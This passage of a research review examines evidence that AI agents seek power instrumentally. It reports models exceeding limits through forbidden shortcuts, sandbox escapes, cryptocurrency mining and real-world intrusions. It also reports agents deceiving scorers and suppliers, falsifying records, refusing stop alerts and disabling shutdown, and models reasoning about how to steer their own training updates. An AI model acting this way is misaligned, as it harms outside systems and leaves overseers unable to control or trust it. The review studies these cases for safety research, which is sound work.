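| With critical stakes | No | 4 |
| With critical stakes and a threat to existence | No | 3 |
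| Shortcut useful | Yes | 17 |
| Shortcut useless | Yes | 1 |
| Official procedure blocked | No | 37 |

The two versions that allowed the shortcut differed only in whether it helped with the task. A general drive to gather resources or stay running should have appeared in both, but the models took the useless shortcut only once. This suggests that they took shortcuts to complete the task. They also took more shortcuts when the policy was vague (14) than when it was clear (4). Imitation of stories about threatened machines is a poor explanation, because mentioning a threat to existence didn't increase the number of shortcuts.

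Models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2%) when the official procedure was open and the policy clearly forbade the shortcut. Blocking the procedure raised this to 18%. In one task with the procedure blocked, an agent needed another 500 credits to keep a service going. GLM-5.1 took them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Across the benchmark, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of taking the shortcut, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

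In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the problem. The models may therefore have taken some of the shortcuts because they had no acceptable way to stop.

These comparisons show what triggers the behaviour in finished models, but not where it came from. Training on many tasks could have taught the models to look for another route whenever the official one fails, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't test the same model before and after such training.

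### Access that lasts from one task to the next

In *SysAdmin*, unlike in the tests described so far, extra access a model gained on one task might have helped it with the next. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models a series of ten system-administration tasks on the same simulated computer, in one continuous conversation. Nothing was reset between tasks, and each model could see the names of the upcoming ones. The researchers ran the series ten times with each model under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total.

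A judge model flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, which included creating lasting access, gaining unneeded privileges and collecting unneeded data. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Azarm and colleagues told a model to seek power, the judge detected power-seeking in all 40 runs.

Even without resets, the models rarely secured more than they needed. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because people checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge passed, and the judge ignored unneeded privileges where using them was standard practice.

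Threatening to terminate any model that passed fewer than 70% of the tests didn't raise the overall rate, which before correction was 1.0% with the threat and 2.0% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by openly returning to earlier tasks and trying to fix its failures. This could be self-preservation, but the operator also wanted the model to pass those tests. Threatening termination for something unrelated to the tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

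Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate seems to have a different cause. It often started later tasks on the list before anyone assigned them, and Azarm and colleagues attribute much of its apparent power-seeking to such errors.

The models were much less willing to stop when told to. Partway through some runs, they received a security alert with instructions to abandon their work and a code that their original instructions had given them for this purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the alerts, reasoning that they came as user messages and that an attacker might have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message instead. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately from power-seeking. The refusals may have come from training to resist instructions hidden by attackers, such as the tool-use tasks in the previous section. Sending the alert through a channel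 the models trusted would test this, but the researchers couldn't send Claude system messages mid-conversation.

### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model version of the key experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal in a maze described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key. When the researchers removed the door, the model still collected the key in 17 of 100 runs. Of the moves that didn't shorten its remaining route to the goal, 75% took it towards the key.

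In a third maze, two paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. The paths were equally short, so even a slight preference for having a key could produce this result. A detour in the second maze is better evidence that the agent tends to pick up keys whether or not they are useful.

Ordinary pursuit of the task can't explain the detour, but the other three explanations remain. The model may have learned that keys are useful from training on tasks, or from written descriptions of games. The prompt also included an explanation of what keys and doors do, which might have suggested that the key mattered. Arghal and colleagues compared the third maze with an identical one without a key, but a better control would replace the key with an equally prominent object that has no obvious use. Testing the model before reinforcement learning would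 then help show whether the habit came from tasks or from text.

### Prompted goals and patterns from text

A prompt can supply the goal that makes instrumental behaviour worthwhile. *SchemeArena* (2026) varied whether agents had an explicit long-term goal and whether they were under pressure. Scheming rose sharply when the researchers added the goal, with rates ranging from 74% in OpenAI's o1 to 81% in Qwen3-8B. Adding pressure to the goal made little further difference. Some scheming occurred without either, so the goal doesn't fully explain the behaviour, but most of it seems to depend on what the agent is currently trying to achieve.

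Training on text, without any reward from tasks, can also change what models say they want. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy and lasting memory, although the training text mentioned none of these. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. These results support the imitation explanation for models' statements but are weaker evidence about their behavior.

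Models sometimes protect other models too. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found this behaviour in all seven models they tested. The Jerusalem Post reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when another model was present, but only 1% when it was alone. A general drive to survive should also appear when a model works alone. According to another Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others. Replacing the other model with an equally useful ordinary program would test whether the effect depends on the companion being an AI.

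### Money in simulated businesses

Long business simulations give agents time to build up resources. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models, each of which ran the business six times, starting with $500 each time. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. All three deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

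Money is the objective here, so accumulating it is not evidence of a general drive. The deception is more informative because it shows how far the models will go for that objective, but pursuit of the task explains that too. Other simulations have similar scoring. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), farmers, roasters and retailers each maximise their own income, and in *AutoVend* (2026), one agent supplies 20 sites from a shared warehouse.

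Recognising the test can also change how a model uses resources. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from its paper. The model suspected that suppliers and complaints were part of the test, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its caution may therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle money in a real business.

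A better test for a drive would set a fixed target. If an agent needed only $2,000 by the end of the year, researchers could see whether it kept taking risks or deceiving suppliers once its balance was safely above that amount. To test option-keeping, they could tell some agents exactly what they would have to buy and leave others uncertain. Under Jones and Ostroy's account of flexibility, only the uncertain agents should hold extra cash. If both groups held the same reserve, this would suggest that they were holding cash out of habit.

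### Varying the number of training tasks

The argument from many tasks also predicts that the mix of training tasks affects how strong these habits are. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents trained in one environment, in several environments one after another, and in a mixture. The agents' skills carried over substantially better when they trained in several environments. But the study measured performance and didn't test whether the agents gathered useless resources or kept unnecessary options open.

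None of the studies above combines both parts. Researchers could adapt the maze experiment outlined in the section on small trained agents by training some copies of one language model on narrow mixes of tasks and others on broad mixes. They would also need to test the original model and use several neutral wordings. If the broadly trained copies acquired more useless resources than both the original and the narrowly trained copies, the difference would be hard to explain by task pursuit, imitation or wording alone.

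Such a study would need many more runs than the existing tests. In *Instrumental Choices*, the models took the useless shortcut in about 0.5% of runs. Researchers would need about 860 runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 2%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each model 21 times in that version. If the true rate were 2%, 21 runs would include no cases about two-thirds of the time.

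## Incidents and audits of large AI systems

AI developers can study millions of runs from training, evaluation and internal use, while researchers who test finished models usually have a few hundred or a few thousand. In 2025 and 2026, several developers published cases in which agents took access or resources that their tasks had not granted. How much each case bears on the argument from many tasks depends on whether it arose in training, what the access or resource was for, whether it lasted beyond the episode, and whether training rewarded taking it.

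### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The clearest case from training involved ROME, an open model that writes code and runs commands. According to its developers' technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running commands. The agent had started mining on processors meant for training. In one episode, it had also opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone get in past the firewall.

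Neither the prompts nor the tasks called for these behaviours. In most of the tests in the previous section, models took what helped them finish, but an agent repairing software can't normally use cryptocurrency to pass its tests. The developers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but they don't explain what purpose the mining would have served.

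Their account of the incident doesn't reveal whether these episodes scored well. ROME's programming tasks came with tests of the finished code, so mining probably made little difference to the score. Suppose 60% of attempts pass with or without mining, and training compares each score with that average. A passing attempt then pushes the agent towards everything it did, mining included, with a strength of 0.4, while a failing attempt pushes it away with a strength of 0.6. The average push towards mining is

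0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

A few lucky passes could still reinforce mining for a while. Mining could also have spread as a by-product of behavior that did earn reward, such as trying out whatever a machine allows.

The outside connection could have outlasted its episode, though the developers don't report how long it stayed open. The mining could have recurred even if no resource survived between episodes, because the same network could start again from scratch. The recurrence also doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the behaviour. The text that language models learn from probably includes mining scripts and accounts of hijacked servers, and the developers report no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. They responded by building tasks with hidden security traps, and example attempts that avoided them, for use in later training.

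### A message board for isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

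Each task required an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some tasks in which the weakness couldn't be exploited. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository, and one agent turned the repository into a message board.

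Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the flag alone would have been enough. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it by replacing the target programs, altering their own records or interfering with the grading. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, all of them apparently small tests.

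The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked, and this seems to have been a more important goal than finding answers. Along the way they used exposed login details, a cloud computer rented by another company's customer, and eventually administrator rights over the software repository. These are standard examples of instrumental resources, but the agents' recorded reasoning connects them to the score. The case also fits the incentive described earlier for tasks with hidden grading.

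Messages stayed on the board after their senders' runs had ended, and resets that wiped an agent's recent memory left them in place. Some agents set up programs to send information about the scorer back to the board after they had submitted their work. Later agents could therefore use the board's contents despite the resets.

Some agents also took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left, and told agents that had already seen a forbidden flag that they had no score to lose. An agent that expects to score 0 loses nothing by helping, but it gains nothing either. Incentives across episodes would favour such help only if training credited an agent with the later success of others. METR also found that the agents' reasoning showed a general inclination to help peers, which the score on a single task doesn't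 explain.

All this happened in an evaluation. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover that period. It is therefore still unknown whether training rewarded agents for using the boards or for the cheating they planned on them.

### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported several cases from its own evaluations. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

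In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software repository, which required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. To buy a phone number, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened the account and uploaded harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

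Mythos 5 and ROME both tried to obtain cryptocurrency, but only Mythos 5 had an identifiable use for it. Getting money was several steps removed from capturing the flag, and Mythos 5 switched to a free route when one was available. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise. The effects on outside systems persisted after the episodes because resetting the sandbox could not undo them, but each incident involved only one copy of Claude working alone.

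Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data protected by an access token or a fee, and got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking incidents.

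According to a Korean summary of that report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), the cases it describes in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Claude used the data and extra access it gained for the task at hand, although a form submitted to a real website remains submitted after the attempt ends.

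This resembles the result of *Instrumental Choices*, where blocking the official procedure made models much more likely to take a forbidden shortcut. Neither evaluation nor internal use normally updates a model, so the actions earned no training reward where they occurred. But earlier training could have rewarded persistence on many tasks. Suppose an agent reaches a dead end where stopping scores 0 and a workaround succeeds 20% of the time, for a score of 1. If the scorer notices workarounds with probability q and gives them −1, trying one is worth

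0.2(1 − q) − q = 0.2 − 1.2q.

Training then favours the workaround unless the scorer detects at least one in six uses of it. This pressure would exist on any task with dead ends, whatever the task rewards.

Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the October cases. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks the evaluations could have specified the targets, permitted actions and network limits more precisely. But ambiguous requests are also common in real use, so Anthropic doesn't rely on better wording alone. It has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checks its security and monitoring.

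### The Mythos 5.2 audit

Auditors put a model in a fixed set of situations and count what it does, so that models can be compared. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newest model was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests.

A lower rate of leaving the sandbox in an evaluation doesn't by itself show whether training ever rewarded that behaviour, what the model's goal was outside the sandbox, or whether it would have kept any access for a later task. But Mythos 5.2 was also better at finding software vulnerabilities, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily leave its sandbox more often.

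Part of the fall could come from the model recognising tests better. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic measures how often Mythos 5.2 treats a situation as a test but offers little evidence of how this changes its behaviour. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

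If the 43% also applied to the sandbox scenarios, and the model never crossed the boundary in those cases, its rate in the remaining 57% would be roughly 1.75 times the overall measured rate (1/0.57). The true difference could be larger if there was awareness that the readings did not detect.

Monitoring actual use avoids some of this problem, although it catches only what the monitors recognise. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

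### Reasoning about the next update

Training updates persist through resets, and a model that understood this could try to influence those updates. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found reasoning of this kind in GLM-5.3.

While reading transcripts of standard evaluations, Højmark and Newman noticed that a model occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models, a behavior they call update-aware reasoning. For instance, it might reason that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. The test environments mentioned neither training nor future models, and the researchers had not tried to prompt such reasoning. In their examples, the model seems to treat the goals it is protecting as the ones its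 developers intended.

The model tried to preserve its goals, which Omohundro lists as a drive separate from self-protection. It did not take outside access or computing power. If the episodes had been part of training, the effect could have lasted through every reset. But they were evaluations, so the model was wrong whenever it assumed that an update would follow.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that update-aware reasoning developed during reinforcement learning from elaborate thinking about tests and rewards. It would then be a by-product of working out what the scorer rewards, a habit that can raise scores on almost any task. Training could maintain this reasoning without giving credit for rewards in later episodes. If a model reasons about the update and then chooses an action that earns a high reward, the update strengthens both the action and the reasoning before it. The evaluations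 don't show whether this happened. Højmark and Newman recommend looking for update-aware reasoning throughout training, because a model with bad goals could use it to behave well only until training ended.

### From cases to frequencies

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible, but to estimate how common it is, we also need to know how many times it could have happened. Anthropic's hacking incidents are unusual because Anthropic published several figures that could serve as that count.

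| What is counted | Out of | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs in the first three incidents | 141,000 transcripts from hacking evaluations with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs in all four incidents | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 | Attempts at a simulated version of its incident | 80% |

The three figures measure different things, and none estimates how often Claude would do this for an ordinary user. The 481 million transcripts include many in which Claude had no connection to misuse, while the simulation recreates circumstances close to those in which Mythos 5 had already failed. Newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of attempts at the same simulation.

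The OpenAI case has the same difficulty. Over half of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of all of them did. The 700 attackers also weren't independent, because one agent found the login details and posted them, and hundreds of others followed. They therefore count as closer to one event than to 700 when estimating how often such an attack begins.

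Incidents can also go undetected, which adds a further bias. ROME's developers learned of the mining from a firewall, not from their training statistics, so the same behaviour without suspicious traffic might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access. Companies also choose which cases to publish and are more likely to investigate severe ones. Missed cases make the behaviour look rarer than it is, while the attention to severe cases can make it look worse than it typically is.

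### Why the cause is hard to find

The first explanation of an incident often changes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions. METR later concluded that they did so mainly to understand the scorer. In July, Anthropic thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September.

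Anthropic changed its mind after restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another incident, was much less likely to proceed when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. Such experiments can show what a finished model responds to, but not which training tasks made it respond that way.

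Anthropic examined its training data and models back to the Claude 4 series to find the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward them. Adding more alignment tasks to the training mix reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic identified no single root cause. These findings cover only one of the two faults it found. The other, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish the task, is closer to what the argument from many tasks predicts.

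METR could do less because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and its investigators couldn't run the internal OpenAI model that was mainly responsible. For example, METR couldn't determine from transcripts alone why the agents worried that a scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, or may have taken it from the benchmark's paper.

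To find the cause, researchers would have to follow a behaviour through training and measure what makes it more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It lets researchers measure and compare the pressures that change how often a trait appears during reinforcement learning. A measurement of this kind could show whether ROME's mining earned reward or persisted only because nothing penalised it.
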